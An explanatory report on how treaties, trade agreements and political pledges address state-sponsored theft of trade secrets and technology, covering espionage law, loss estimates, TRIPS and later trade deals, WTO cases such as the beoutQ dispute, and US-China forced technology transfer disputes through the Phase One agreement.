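# International agreements on protecting sensitive technology and curbing intellectual property theft between states

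## What states take from one another and which promises cover it

States protect valuable technology from one another partly through agreements. Some are treaties that require governments to protect the inventions and secrets of foreign companies. Others are public pledges not to steal, common lists of goods that need an export licence, or arrangements in which allies share secret designs and promise to guard them. The technology ranges from drug formulas and jet engines to computer chips and artificial intelligence models. Some of it is sensitive, meaning that a state restricts its spread for security or strategic economic reasons. Much of this sensitive technology is dual-use, which means it has both civilian and military uses.

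Governments want such agreements because their own laws mostly stop at the border. A state can jail an employee who sells blueprints, but it can do little about a foreign officer who copies them from abroad on his government's orders. In his foreword to the Australian Institute of Criminology's *The cost of espionage* (2025), Australia's Director-General of Security wrote that even countries Australia considers friendly were spying on it. Most of the public argument, however, concerns China and the United States. In April 2026 the US Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on "China's Ongoing Theft of U.S. Innovation", at which Mark Cohen, a former American intellectual property attaché in Beijing, presented *Practical Proposals to Address Intellectual Property Misappropriation from China* (2026).

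### Patents, copyrights and trade secrets

"Intellectual property" covers several legal rights that work differently. A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention in the country that granted it, usually for twenty years from filing. In exchange, the inventor publishes how the invention works. Anyone can then read the design without stealing it, but using it without a licence infringes the patent. Copyright protects the particular form of a text, picture or computer program but not the underlying ideas, so a rival may write new code that does the same job.

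A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Coca-Cola's recipe and Google's search algorithm are standard examples. *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft* (Ciuriak and Ptashkina, 2021) also includes "negative" information, such as failed designs and research that led nowhere, which can save a competitor years. The protection has no time limit, but it ends as soon as the information becomes generally known. A court can award damages for a leaked formula but cannot make it secret again. The law generally does not stop a competitor from reaching the same result through its own research or by taking apart a product bought on the open market.

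### Routes out of a country and the instruments aimed at them

The agreements differ in legal force. A treaty binds the states that join it. If one of them breaks it, the others have a legal claim, and some treaties let a court or panel decide that claim. A political commitment is a public promise between governments that is not legally binding. A government that breaks one becomes less trusted and may face sanctions, but the injured state has no legal claim for the breach. Governments still often choose political commitments because they can conclude them quickly and usually without a vote in parliament.

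Police and courts enforce national law against people and companies, but they have limited reach when the thief works for another state. Fidler pointed out in *Economic Cyber Espionage and International Law* (2013) that treaties on extradition and legal assistance are of little use when the government receiving the request is the suspected sponsor. If the spy is a diplomat, the host country can normally only expel them.

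| Route | What happens | Main instrument | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Intruders copy files from a company's network, often from abroad | Pledges not to steal for commercial gain, such as the US-China pledge of 2015 | Political commitment |
| Insiders | An employee or contractor passes on secrets that the job gives them access to | Trade secret and espionage laws; World Trade Organization (WTO) rules require members to protect trade secrets | National law, partly under a treaty |
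| Forced disclosure | A government makes market access depend on handing over know-how or source code | Clauses in trade agreements | Treaty |
| Purchase of companies | A foreign buyer acquires a firm along with its staff, patents and secrets | Government screening of foreign investment | National law |
| Smuggling | A seller ships listed goods, or sends listed know-how, without a licence | Export controls, which groups of states coordinate | National law, mostly under political commitments |
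| Lawful copying and reverse engineering | A rival studies publications or dismantles a product | Patents, copyright and contract terms, where they apply | National law, partly under treaties |

A state can use several of these routes at once. The Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property (IP Commission, 2017), a private bipartisan group, described China as obtaining American technology from US firms inside China, from third countries, and from the United States by both hacking and older methods. In *The New Industrial Espionage* (The American Interest, 2014), a former head of American counterintelligence listed car braking and battery technology, high-speed rail, aeronautical test data and pharmaceutical formulas among the things Western firms had lost.

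The last row of the table matters because no agreement forbids copying as such. Copying has always been a large part of how industries catch up, and a government that objects to a foreign rival's success has to show that the rival did more than study and imitate. Governments and companies disagree about whether training one AI model on the outputs of another goes beyond imitation.

### Why international law does not plainly forbid spying

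No treaty specifically prohibits espionage in peacetime. Under the *Lotus* principle, from a 1927 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, a state may do what no rule prohibits, so anyone who calls such espionage unlawful has to show that it breaks a more general rule.

The usual reference point is the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a non-binding 2017 study in which an international group of experts set out how existing law applies to cyber operations. NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia (CCDCOE) sponsored the study and summarises it in an online guide, *Peacetime cyber espionage*. Under Rule 32, spying by computer does not in itself violate international law, though the method may. If a state's spy wrecked a factory's control system while copying its files, the damage would put the state in breach of international law. Most of the experts held that a spying purpose does not make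 an otherwise unlawful operation lawful, but a minority thought that for some operations it does.

Many lawyers, including experts who worked on the manual, see no difference in general international law between taking a ministry's cables and taking a company's blueprints. The CCDCOE guide therefore concludes that customary law, the unwritten law that forms when states follow a general practice and accept it as law, does not ban commercial espionage by states. Such espionage is the secret taking of business information by or for a government to help its companies.

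Fidler reached the same conclusion by looking at how states behave. They have spied on each other, and tolerated it, for so long that in his view appeals to sovereignty "are not serious claims". He also noted that the Obama administration, in its February 2013 strategy against trade secret theft, called the problem a threat to national security but did not assert that the theft broke international law. A government with large intelligence services has reason to be careful about making that claim, since a rule against foreign intrusions would bind it too.

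Buchan (2016) makes the main opposing case in *The International Legal Regulation of State-Sponsored Cyber Espionage*. He starts with the 1949 Corfu Channel judgment, in which the International Court of Justice found that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sending warships into its waters to collect evidence of illegal minelaying. Buchan reads the judgment to mean that unauthorised entry is enough for a violation, even without damage. Because servers are located on some state's territory, he argues, a foreign agency that breaks into them has entered that territory, whoever owns the machines. If he is right, a foreign agency that copies a private firm's designs from a server in Ohio violates the sovereignty of the United States.

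Buchan rejects the defence that custom must permit spying because nearly every state does it. In Buchan's view, custom grows out of open conduct that states believe to be lawful. Spying is secret, and governments that are caught tend to deny it or plead national security, as President Obama did after Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), disclosed its surveillance programmes in 2013. Brazil's president Dilma Rousseff told the UN General Assembly that the surveillance breached international law. Buchan concedes that most other protests were vaguer, and that China's condemnation deserves some scepticism because it came after a security company had traced a large hacking campaign to the Chinese army.

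Lawyers still disagree about whether sovereignty is a rule that a state can break. *Respect for Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (Schmitt and Vihul, 2017) argues that it is, against two American lawyers, Gary Corn and Robert Taylor, who treat it as a background principle from which narrower prohibitions follow. State opinion may be moving towards Buchan's view. In *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*, Terry (2024) interprets the position of the African Union, which has 55 members, as rejecting the idea that a harmless intrusion leaves sovereignty intact. Terry had earlier argued in *Don't Do as I Do* (2018) that most cyber espionage from abroad is unlawful.

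A separate argument relies on the rule against intervention. In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice described unlawful intervention as coercion in matters that a state may decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy. Many lawyers think the rule does not cover copying a file, because copying does not force a state to decide anything. Buchan would widen "coercion" to cover conduct that undermines a state's authority, except in trivial cases. His argument is strongest for a government's own confidential data. He accepts that it is weaker for a state's commercial dealings, and it therefore offers little protection to a private company's data.

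Catherine Lotrionte, a former CIA lawyer, addressed the company's case in a talk summarised in the Strauss Center's *A Conversation on Economic Espionage with Catherine Lotrionte* (2021). She argued that if theft effectively blocks a country from competing in global markets, then "massive IP-theft is a coercive act". Judging thefts together avoids the problem that any single one looks minor, but it makes legality depend on a total that nobody has measured well, and on proof that theft, rather than cheaper production or subsidies, caused the victim to lose its markets.

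International law allows a state to take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts, to make another state stop a breach, but without a breach there is no such right. In June 2019, John Bolton, then US national security adviser, announced that American cyber operations would expand to answer economic intrusions. Just Security's *U.S. Offensive Cyber Operations against Economic Cyber Intrusions* concluded that the United States would probably struggle to show a breach, and so in most cases could not rely on countermeasures. *Transnational State-Sponsored Cyber Economic Espionage* adds that by the time a victim discovers the theft, the spying may be over, leaving nothing to stop. In every case, a state can still respond with unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling diplomats.

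### Spying for security and spying for companies

American officials distinguish economic spying that informs government policy from spying that benefits companies, a distinction general international law does not make. According to Lotrionte, US agencies collect economic intelligence, for instance on currency values or another country's position in trade talks, to inform foreign and security policy, but they do not steal a foreign firm's secrets and pass them to an American competitor. Samuel Rascoff, a law professor, cites 1992 congressional testimony by Robert Gates, then director of central intelligence, and treats this restraint as having developed within the intelligence community.

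In diplomacy, Washington objects to the theft of information for commercial gain but accepts that foreign services will keep stealing it for other purposes. A State Department official said in July 2014 that the United States and China fundamentally disagreed about whether cyber-enabled economic espionage was acceptable. According to The Diplomat (2015), at home the United States prosecutes spying for national security purposes, but it concedes that it would not normally ask China through diplomatic channels to stop it. Even the American indictment of Chinese military hackers in May 2014 fitted this distinction loosely, because only one of its 31 counts concerned the transfer of trade secrets to civilian firms.

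Other governments have had reasons to doubt the American distinction between spying for national security and spying to help companies compete. Lotrionte says France and China historically did not draw it, and American intelligence reports in the early 1990s found more than a dozen countries, including allies, spying on US companies. Where the state owns large companies, national and commercial interests are hard to separate. The Snowden documents also hurt the American case, since the NSA's alleged targets included the Brazilian oil company Petrobras. Spying on an oil company is compatible with the American rule if no American competitor receives the results, but outsiders cannot check whether one does. Fidler found that China and many other countries regarded economic espionage as ordinary espionage and saw the United States as one of its most active practitioners.

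The distinction nevertheless entered diplomatic texts. In November 2015, two months after the US-China pledge, the G20 leaders declared that no country should conduct or support the theft of intellectual property by digital means "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Because the test is intent, a state that steals an engine design can claim that it did so for its air force rather than its companies.

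### How much theft costs

Lotrionte's argument depends on scale, and so does much of the political case for tariffs and sanctions. The figure that American politicians quote most often comes from the IP Commission, which in 2017 put the annual cost to the US economy at between $225 billion and $600 billion. It added up three items:

- Counterfeit and pirated goods came to $29 billion. The Commission took $143 billion of trade in fakes and assumed that a fifth of it displaced genuine sales.
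- Pirated software came to $18 billion, or 0.1% of US output.
- Trade secret theft came to between $180 billion and $540 billion, or 1% to 3% of output.

The trade secret item thus makes up about four-fifths of the low total and nine-tenths of the high one, and it has the weakest evidence behind it. It comes from a 2014 study by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers and CREATe.org, a non-profit. As Passman (2014) told the Senate on behalf of CREATe.org, companies often do not know of a theft or do not disclose it, so the study used proxies such as fraud, corruption, copyright theft and black-market activity. A country's rate of narcotics trafficking, for example, is a poor measure of how many engine designs it loses. Ciuriak and Ptashkina object that the estimate is not based on actual cases.

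*The 600 Billion Dollar China IP Echo Chamber* (Cohen, China IPR, 2019) traces the history of such estimates. Figures of $200 billion to $250 billion a year had circulated in Washington since at least the early 2000s, while the meaning of "IP theft" shifted from fake goods towards technology. Commentators often base China's share on customs data, which cover counterfeit goods such as handbags and shoes but not stolen trade secrets. China and Hong Kong were the source of 87% of the counterfeits that US officers seized. Official studies were more cautious. The US Government Accountability Office decided in 2010 that it could not produce its own estimate for counterfeiting and piracy. The US International Trade Commission estimated in May 2011 that losses from infringement in China were $48.2 billion, within a range of $14.2 billion to $90.5 billion. The range was wide because many firms could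 not calculate their losses.

Narrower definitions give smaller totals. *How Much Have the Chinese Actually Taken?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, put losses from Chinese cyber espionage at $20 billion to $30 billion a year. It suggested that the total over more than two decades might reach $600 billion, which is the IP Commission's upper estimate for a single year. Part of the gap comes from how one values a stolen design. CSIS's *Put China's Intellectual Property Theft in a Larger Context* argues for valuing it by what a product made with it would earn, and calls using its development cost the most common error. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, *The U.S. Needs a More Accurate Estimate of China's Commercial Espionage*, puts annual losses much higher, at $5 trillion or more. The economist Dean Baker (2017), in *Media's Biased Reporting on China Serves Only the Rich and Powerful*,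 thought even $600 billion a year absurd, since it exceeded a quarter of all US exports.

The Australian Institute of Criminology has tried a more direct count, estimating that espionage of all kinds cost Australia at least A$12.5 billion in 2023–24, including the cost of guarding against it. Stolen intellectual property and trade secrets accounted for about A$2.5 billion, according to a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, UTS (2026). The commentary describes the method behind a further A$0.3 billion for insider threats as poorly grounded. The institute counted only information taken by or for a foreign government, so its estimate leaves out the counterfeit goods and pirated software in the American total.

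## Trade treaties that require states to protect trade secrets

The main treaty on this subject is the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS). It took effect in 1995 and binds every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO), including the United States and, since 2001, China. TRIPS sets minimum standards for patents, copyright, trademarks and trade secrets, and a member can take another to a WTO panel for failing to meet them. Few other agreements on technology give an injured state a process so close to a court. The article on trade secrets requires governments to offer companies legal remedies, but it has no express rule about governments taking trade secrets themselves.

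### What Article 39 requires

Article 39 of the WTO's TRIPS Agreement protects trade secrets, which it calls "undisclosed information", if they meet three conditions. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A particular combination of components can meet the first condition even if engineers know each component separately. The third condition can matter after a hack, because the defendant may argue that the company guarded its files badly.

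Companies and individuals must have "the possibility of preventing" others from acquiring, using or disclosing such information without consent "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". A footnote says that phrase covers "at least" breach of contract, breach of confidence and inducing someone else to commit a breach. It also covers third parties who acquire the information knowing of such conduct, or who are grossly negligent in not knowing. The footnote does not mention hacking, but the words "at least" leave room for it, and a tribunal would find it hard to justify treating hacking as more honest than breach of contract.

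The idea of honest practices comes from Article 10bis of the Paris Convention, an older treaty on patents and trademarks. The article requires members to protect one another's nationals against unfair competition, which it defines as any competitive act contrary to honest practices in industry or commerce. Article 39 treats trade secret protection as part of that duty, so the holder of a secret can object only to dishonest ways of getting or using it.

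TRIPS also requires members to open their civil courts to the holders of any right the agreement covers (Article 42). Judges must be able to order infringers to stop and to pay damages. Article 61 requires criminal penalties only for wilful trademark counterfeiting and copyright piracy on a commercial scale, so each member can decide whether to make trade secret theft a crime.

### Whether the duty covers a government's own spying

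A state's intelligence service might copy a foreign company's engine designs and give them to a domestic manufacturer. *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage* (Malawer, 2015) argued that the United States should respond to such thefts by suing China at the WTO under TRIPS. Malawer thought the case had a significant chance of success and might at least produce a settlement. Its success depends on whether the TRIPS duty to give companies legal remedies also forbids governments to steal from them.

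On a narrow reading, TRIPS does not prohibit a state from stealing trade secrets abroad. A state meets its obligation once it has a trade secret law and courts that apply it, and the victim still has both in its own country. *WTO arbitration on China's standard patents policy threatens TRIPS balance* (2026), from the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, makes the general point that TRIPS obliges members to make enforcement available but does not guarantee its results. The reference to "commercial practices" also suggests rules for businesses, and a spy agency is not obviously a business competitor. Where the drafters wanted to regulate how governments handle secrets, they wrote a specific rule, Article 39.3, which requires governments to protect the test data they collect from makers of new medicines and farm chemicals before approving those products.

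Article 39 can be read more widely to cover theft by governments, because it lets a company act against "others" who take its secrets dishonestly and makes no exception for governments. States must also carry out treaties in good faith, and a state that promises to protect foreign companies' secrets while stealing them abroad arguably defeats the purpose of its promise.

In July 2025, WTO arbitrators weakened what had been the main objection to applying China's TRIPS duties to conduct outside China, which was that intellectual property law works country by country. The European Union had brought the case, *China – Enforcement of Intellectual Property Rights* (DS611), which concerned patents that manufacturers must use to meet a technical standard, for example in mobile phones. In disputes over royalties, Chinese courts had ordered patent owners not to sue or enforce judgments abroad, and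 had backed those orders with daily fines.

*China – Enforcement of IP Rights* (Oke, 2025) describes how the arbitrators reversed the panel's interpretation of Article 1.1, which says that members "shall give effect to" TRIPS. The panel took this to mean only that each member must implement the agreement within its own legal system. The arbitrators considered "give effect" broader than "implement", the word used in the rest of Article 1.1, and pointed to articles that require members to cooperate with one another. Article 7 also says that intellectual property protection should contribute to a balance of rights and obligations. They concluded that a member must not frustrate the protection that other members grant in their own territories. Australia had supported the wider view and, according to DFAT's *Executive Summary of Australia's Third Party Written Submission* (2025), argued that the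 panel had also misapplied the principle of good faith.

A complainant could use the same reasoning against espionage. TRIPS requires the United States to protect trade secrets on its territory, and a foreign agency that systematically copies them undermines that protection. But the comparison is imperfect. The arbitrators found a breach of Article 28, read together with Article 1.1, and rejected the EU's claims under two articles on enforcement. Article 28 gives patent owners exclusive rights, which Article 39 does not give to holders of trade secrets. The Chinese orders also kept patent owners out of foreign courts, whereas a hacked company can still sue at home, even if it has little hope of collecting anything.

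The award binds only China and the EU. Nirmalya Syam, writing for the South Centre, argues that it goes beyond the text of Article 1.1 and could expose legitimate public-interest measures to challenge. He also warns that it lets in "non-violation" complaints by another route. In these, a member argues that another's conduct has deprived it of benefits it could expect from a treaty, even though the conduct breaks no specific rule. Such complaints would suit espionage well, but Article 64 of TRIPS barred them for the first five years. Members repeatedly extended the bar, and Syam still described the complaints as excluded in March 2026.

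The narrow reading follows the words of Article 39 more closely, though the wider one is easier to argue than it was before 2025. A complainant might do better to avoid the question and focus on the company that received the stolen designs. If that company knew where the designs came from, the footnote to Article 39 covers its acquisition of them, and the victim could sue the company in the courts of the spying state. If those courts refused to hear the case, or the government prevented the victim from bringing it, the state would be breaking Articles 39 and 42 on its own territory.

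No WTO member appears to have brought a case over espionage on any of these theories. The United States' 2018 WTO complaint about China's treatment of foreign technology challenged licensing rules, not hacking. Two likely reasons are legal uncertainty and the difficulty of proving a secret operation. Governments with large intelligence services are also as wary here as they are in general international law of a rule that would bind them.

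### What the CPTPP and the USMCA add

Two later trade agreements require states to do more to protect trade secrets than TRIPS does. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) took effect in 2018, and its members include Japan, Australia, Canada and Britain. The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement in 2020.

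Article 18.78 of the CPTPP repeats the central duty of Article 39 but specifies that companies must have legal means to protect their secrets from state-owned enterprises as well as from others. A member's law therefore cannot shield a company merely because the state owns it. The article also requires criminal penalties for at least one of three acts: wilful unauthorised access to a trade secret held in a computer system, wilful misappropriation, and fraudulent or wilful unauthorised disclosure. Members may limit the offence to certain cases, such as acts that a foreign economic entity directs or benefits from, or acts that harm national security. The negotiators clearly had foreign-sponsored theft in mind, but they required members to punish thieves without also having governments promise not to steal.

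Article 20.69 of the USMCA also names state-owned enterprises. Article 20.71 requires criminal penalties for wilful misappropriation itself, which leaves governments less choice than the CPTPP's list. Another article covers government officials who learn trade secrets that companies submit in civil, criminal or regulatory proceedings. Central government officials may not disclose these secrets outside their official duties, and the penalties must include fines, dismissal and imprisonment. This protects a company against a regulator who leaks its files to a competitor, but does little against an intelligence officer whose official duties may include taking them.

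China belongs to neither agreement, although it applied to join the CPTPP in 2021. TRIPS therefore remains the main treaty for a complaint against China, along with narrower promises not to force companies to hand over technology.

### Saudi Arabia and the pirated football broadcasts

The closest precedent for such a complaint is a dispute over television broadcasts. In June 2017 Saudi Arabia broke off relations with Qatar, accusing it of supporting terrorism, which Qatar denied. Saudi authorities banned the distribution of channels from beIN, a Qatari broadcaster that held the regional rights to major football competitions. In August a pirate service called beoutQ began retransmitting beIN's broadcasts. Qatar complained to the WTO, and the panel issued its report, *Saudi Arabia – Protection of Intellectual Property Rights* (DS567), in June 2020.

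The panel first had to decide what the Saudi government had done. beIN had asked several Saudi law firms to sue beoutQ, and all had declined. Seven football organisations, including FIFA and the English Premier League, had approached nine firms, also without success. Saudi news outlets had reported that people who expressed sympathy for Qatar online could face five years in prison or a fine of about $800,000. Saudi officials had also emailed 39 rights holders a circular warning that unlicensed distributors could lose their intellectual property protection. Saudi Arabia replied that lawyers were free to choose their clients and that it had received no credible evidence against beoutQ.

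The panel found two breaches of TRIPS. Saudi Arabia prevented beIN from getting lawyers and thus from using the civil courts, contrary to Articles 41.1 and 42. It also failed to apply criminal penalties to beoutQ, contrary to Article 61, despite evidence that people or entities under Saudi jurisdiction ran the service. Qatar had alleged that the Saudi government itself took part in the piracy. The panel based its finding on the failure to prosecute, so it did not have to decide whether a government breaks TRIPS by infringing rights itself.

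Saudi Arabia's defence was Article 73, the agreement's security exception, a clause that lets a state set aside its obligations to protect its essential security interests. The relevant part covers action that a member "considers necessary" and takes "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The panel borrowed a four-step test from *Russia – Traffic in Transit*, a 2019 decision on the equivalent clause for trade in goods:

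1. Does a war or other emergency in international relations exist?
2. Did the state act during that emergency?
3. Has the state described its essential security interests well enough for a panel to check whether its actions are linked to them?
4. Are the actions so remote from the emergency that it is implausible that the state considers them necessary?

A panel decides the first two points for itself but gives the government considerable freedom on the last two. Saudi Arabia said only that it was protecting itself "from the dangers of terrorism and extremism", and the panel in its case accepted this as sufficient.

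At the fourth step, the panel reached different conclusions about the breaches. Saudi Arabia was trying to end all contact between its people and Qataris, and keeping Saudi lawyers away from a Qatari company plausibly served that policy, so the exception excused the breach of Articles 41.1 and 42. But prosecuting beoutQ would not have required anyone to deal with a Qatari, and the piracy also harmed rights holders from other countries. The panel saw no plausible link between the failure to prosecute and security, so the breach of Article 61 stood.

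That result is less encouraging for victims of trade secret theft than it first appears. Qatar won its claim based on the duty to punish copyright piracy, but TRIPS contains no such duty for trade secrets. The exception defeated Qatar's claim about access to civil courts, which is the remedy TRIPS guarantees to companies whose trade secrets are stolen.

### How an espionage complaint would proceed

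A WTO complaint begins with consultations, which normally last up to 60 days. If they fail, the complainant can ask the Dispute Settlement Body, in which all members sit, to set up a panel. The accused state can block the first request, but at the next meeting the panel goes ahead unless every member present, including the complainant, opposes it. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), the United States blocked Brazil's request for a panel on American tariffs in November 2026. In the Saudi case, the US Trade Representative's office (USTR) records that Qatar requested consultations on 1 October 2018 and a panel on 9 November, and that the Dispute Settlement Body deferred the decision at its December meeting.

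An espionage case would first run into serious trouble before the panel, where the complainant must identify a "measure", meaning an act or omission of the accused state, and prove that it exists. The complainant might allege a general policy of stealing secrets, but in the 2025 WTO award in the Chinese patent case, the arbitrators agreed that an unwritten policy requires a high standard of proof. The EU could meet that standard because there was public evidence of the policy. It cited five court decisions, the official promotion of some of them as "typical cases", and statements by China's top court and legislature. China also did not dispute that the conduct was attributable to it. A hacking programme leaves no comparable public record, and the accused government would certainly dispute its role.

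If the complainant instead challenged a single theft, it would need to establish who carried it out or ordered it, which is known as attribution. The panel in the Saudi case applied the general rules of state responsibility, under which a state is responsible for the acts of its own organs and of private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The panel was willing to infer government involvement from circumstances. Because so many law firms had refused to act for beIN, it found it "difficult to conceive of any plausible explanation" other than some form of government instruction, direction or guidance. The supporting evidence included an email in which a Saudi law firm told beIN that the competition authority was threatening to cut off services to the firm's office unless it accepted legal papers on beIN's behalf.

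A panel might draw a similar inference about hackers who repeatedly steal what one state-owned manufacturer needs. But the best proof often comes from intercepted messages or from access to the attackers' own computers, and a government that presents it in Geneva may lose the source. Article 73(a) allows any member to withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The complainant can therefore protect its sources, but doing so weakens its case. The accused state can use the same clause to withhold its own files.

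If the complainant did prove the theft, the accused state could turn to the rest of Article 73 without admitting it. Saudi Arabia denied several of the acts that Qatar alleged, and the panel still let it invoke the exception for the whole dispute. China would probably find it harder than Saudi Arabia did to show that there was an emergency. A political or economic conflict counts as one only if it gives rise to defence, military or public order interests, and China and the United States still have embassies and extensive trade with each other. A government could connect a stolen fighter engine with its security more plausibly than a stolen battery for family cars.

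As a third party in the Saudi case, the United States argued for a much broader exception. It maintained that Article 73(b) is entirely "self-judging", meaning that each government alone decides whether it applies. If a panel accepted that view, China could defeat an American espionage complaint just by invoking the clause. The CPTPP and USMCA exceptions are closer to the American position because they do not limit a government to listed situations such as war or an emergency.

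Even if a state won before the panel, the report would take legal effect only when the Dispute Settlement Body adopted it, which happens almost automatically unless one side appeals. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear them since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new members. On 24 November 2026, Colombia made the 102nd proposal to begin the selection process, on behalf of 132 WTO members. The United States again refused, arguing that the Appellate Body had created rights and obligations that members never agreed to. Wider reform has also stalled. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reported that a two-day meeting in October 2026 produced no concrete decisions.

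A losing state can therefore block adoption of a panel's report indefinitely by appealing "into the void", to a body that cannot hear the case. Saudi Arabia did this on 28 July 2020. According to antidumping.vn's *Saudi Arabia appeals panel report regarding intellectual property measures* (2020), the report could not be adopted until the appeal was complete. Qatar proposed sending the appeal to arbitrators instead, in a communication reproduced in *Ad Hoc Appeal Arbitration under DSU Article 25* (2020). The case ended through diplomacy after Gulf leaders settled their wider quarrel in January 2021. A year later, Egypt Independent reported that Saudi Arabia had withdrawn its appeal and Qatar had suspended its request for adoption. According to the WTO's *Annual Report 2023*, Qatar terminated the dispute in April 2022 without seeking adoption, so the panel's findings never became binding.

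Some members have agreed to send appeals in disputes between them to arbitrators instead, under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). China and the EU both take part, and the EU used the arrangement to obtain its award in the patent case, nearly three and a half years after filing. An EU complaint about Chinese espionage could therefore reach a binding result. The United States does not participate, so China could block an American victory by appealing.

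In the final stage, compliance, the losing state gets a reasonable period to bring its conduct into line with the treaty. If it fails, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs, up to the value of the trade benefits it is losing. Arbitrators settle any dispute over the amount. They would need a defensible figure for the harm caused by the particular thefts at issue, and the national estimates of trade secret losses, which differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, would not supply one. WTO remedies also generally apply only to future conduct, and panels do not normally order compensation for past losses. The remedies therefore suit an unlawful tariff, which a state can repeal, better than a completed theft.

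## Rules against forcing companies to hand over technology and source code

A government that controls entry to a large market can obtain foreign technology without stealing it. It can require a company to share its designs as a condition of entry, and the company may well agree. Critics call this forced technology transfer. TRIPS is of little help, because Article 39 covers secrets taken without the holder's consent. Several governments have therefore negotiated rules against such demands, mostly with China in mind.

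### How governments extract technology without hacking

The best-known method of forcing companies to hand over technology is the compulsory joint venture. From 1994 until 2022, China barred foreign carmakers from owning more than half of any company that made passenger cars in China. They therefore needed a Chinese partner, often a state-owned one, and had to teach the joint venture how to make the cars.

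Licensing rules can have a similar effect. Until 2019, Chinese regulations made foreign licensors liable if their technology infringed someone else's rights, and gave any improvement to whichever side made it, which was often the Chinese licensee. Regulators can also demand drawings, formulas or code before they approve a product, and the outside experts who review the file may work for a competitor. Finally, a state can finance the purchase of a foreign firm. In 2016 a Chinese investor with links to a state chip fund tried to buy Aixtron, a German maker of chip equipment, but President Obama blocked the sale of its American business.

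When China joined the WTO in 2001, it agreed not to make approval of imports or investment depend on technology transfer or on doing research in China (accession protocol, paragraph 7.3). WTO rules contain no general ban on demanding technology in return for market access.

China denies forcing companies to hand over technology. In a white paper of September 2018, its government described the transfers as voluntary contracts from which foreign companies had profited. Foreign carmakers did earn a great deal in China, and many companies around the world sell technology willingly. But when officials can admit one foreign firm and refuse its rivals, each firm has a reason to offer more technology than it would otherwise sell. The pressure is also hard to prove, because officials can apply it in conversation and a company that hopes to stay in China has little reason to testify.

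### The American investigation and the tariffs

Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) investigate foreign trade practices and retaliate against them. USTR opened an investigation of China in August 2017 and published its findings on 22 March 2018. It concluded that China used joint-venture requirements and approval procedures to press American companies to hand over technology, imposed unfair licensing terms, and directed Chinese firms to buy American companies for their technology. It also accused China of hacking.

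USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025) gives the history of the tariffs that followed:

| Start | Chinese goods covered, by annual trade | Additional duty |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July 2018 | $34 billion | 25% |
| 23 August 2018 | $16 billion | 25% |
| September 2018 | $200 billion | 10%, raised to 25% in May 2019 |
| 1 September 2019 | Part of a further $300 billion | 15%, cut to 7.5% in February 2020 |

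Only the first two rounds responded directly to the findings. The United States added the third after China retaliated with tariffs of its own.

China challenged the tariffs at the WTO, and in September 2020 a panel found them inconsistent with American obligations, according to ASIL's *No Unilateral Action*. The United States had argued that the tariffs protected public morals, meaning American norms against theft and coercion. The panel was not persuaded that taxing the chosen products served that purpose. Trade Representative Robert Lighthizer responded in USTR's *WTO Report on US Action Against China Shows Necessity for Reform* (2020) that the WTO was "completely inadequate" to stop China's technology practices. A Chinese statement published by the commerce ministry, MOFCOM, praised the panel's objectivity. The United States then appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which was no longer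 able to hear cases, as Saudi Arabia had done three months earlier.

In October 2026, USTR continued the first tariffs, which cover some $50 billion of goods, at the request of American businesses, according to Law360's *USTR Keeps China Tariffs After Industry Push For Extension*.

### Two WTO complaints and the laws China changed

The United States also challenged the licensing rules at the WTO in case DS542, filed the day after it published its findings. The EU followed in June 2018 with DS549. According to Intellectual Property Watch (2018), the EU alleged that Chinese rules kept foreign owners of intellectual property from freely negotiating technology contracts.

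In December 2018 the EU filed a revised, broader request. IELP Blog's *New EU Consultations Request on (Alleged) Chinese Forced Technology Transfer* (2018) shows that the EU now relied on paragraph 7.3 to argue that China approved some investments only if the foreign partner transferred particular types of technology to the joint venture. EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, added that China required foreign companies to carry out research in China.

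Neither complaint produced a ruling. In June 2019 the United States asked the DS542 panel to suspend its work until the end of the year, and the panel's chairperson reported that China agreed. The case never resumed. Under WTO rules a panel's authority lapses after twelve months of suspension, and *Impact of the WTO Dispute Settlement System on China* counts one case against China that ended this way. The EU never asked for a panel in DS549.

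By then China had changed many of the rules challenged in the complaints. According to Rouse, an intellectual property consultancy, a new Foreign Investment Law of March 2019 forbade officials to force technology transfer "by administrative measures" or to disclose trade secrets learned on duty. That month the State Council, China's cabinet, also deleted the licensing rules on improvements and on liability for infringement. It is unclear how much the WTO cases contributed, because the amendments came during the trade talks and while the tariffs were in force.

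It is easy to check whether a government has deleted a written rule, but the ban on administrative measures is harder to enforce because it depends on companies complaining about the officials who license them. It is also unclear how the ban applies when the pressure comes from a state-owned partner rather than a ministry.

### What the Phase One agreement requires

The two governments signed the binding *Economic and Trade Agreement* (2020), usually called Phase One, on 15 January 2020. Its first two chapters cover intellectual property and technology transfer.

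Chapter 1 requires more on trade secrets than TRIPS does. China must:

- make every person and company potentially liable for misappropriation, not just businesses (Article 1.3);
- list electronic intrusion among the prohibited acts (Article 1.4);
- let courts issue early orders against the use of a stolen secret (Article 1.6);
- stop making proof of actual loss a condition for opening a criminal investigation (Article 1.7);
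- punish officials and outside experts who leak secrets that companies submit to the authorities, and keep competitors of the company from reviewing them (Article 1.9).

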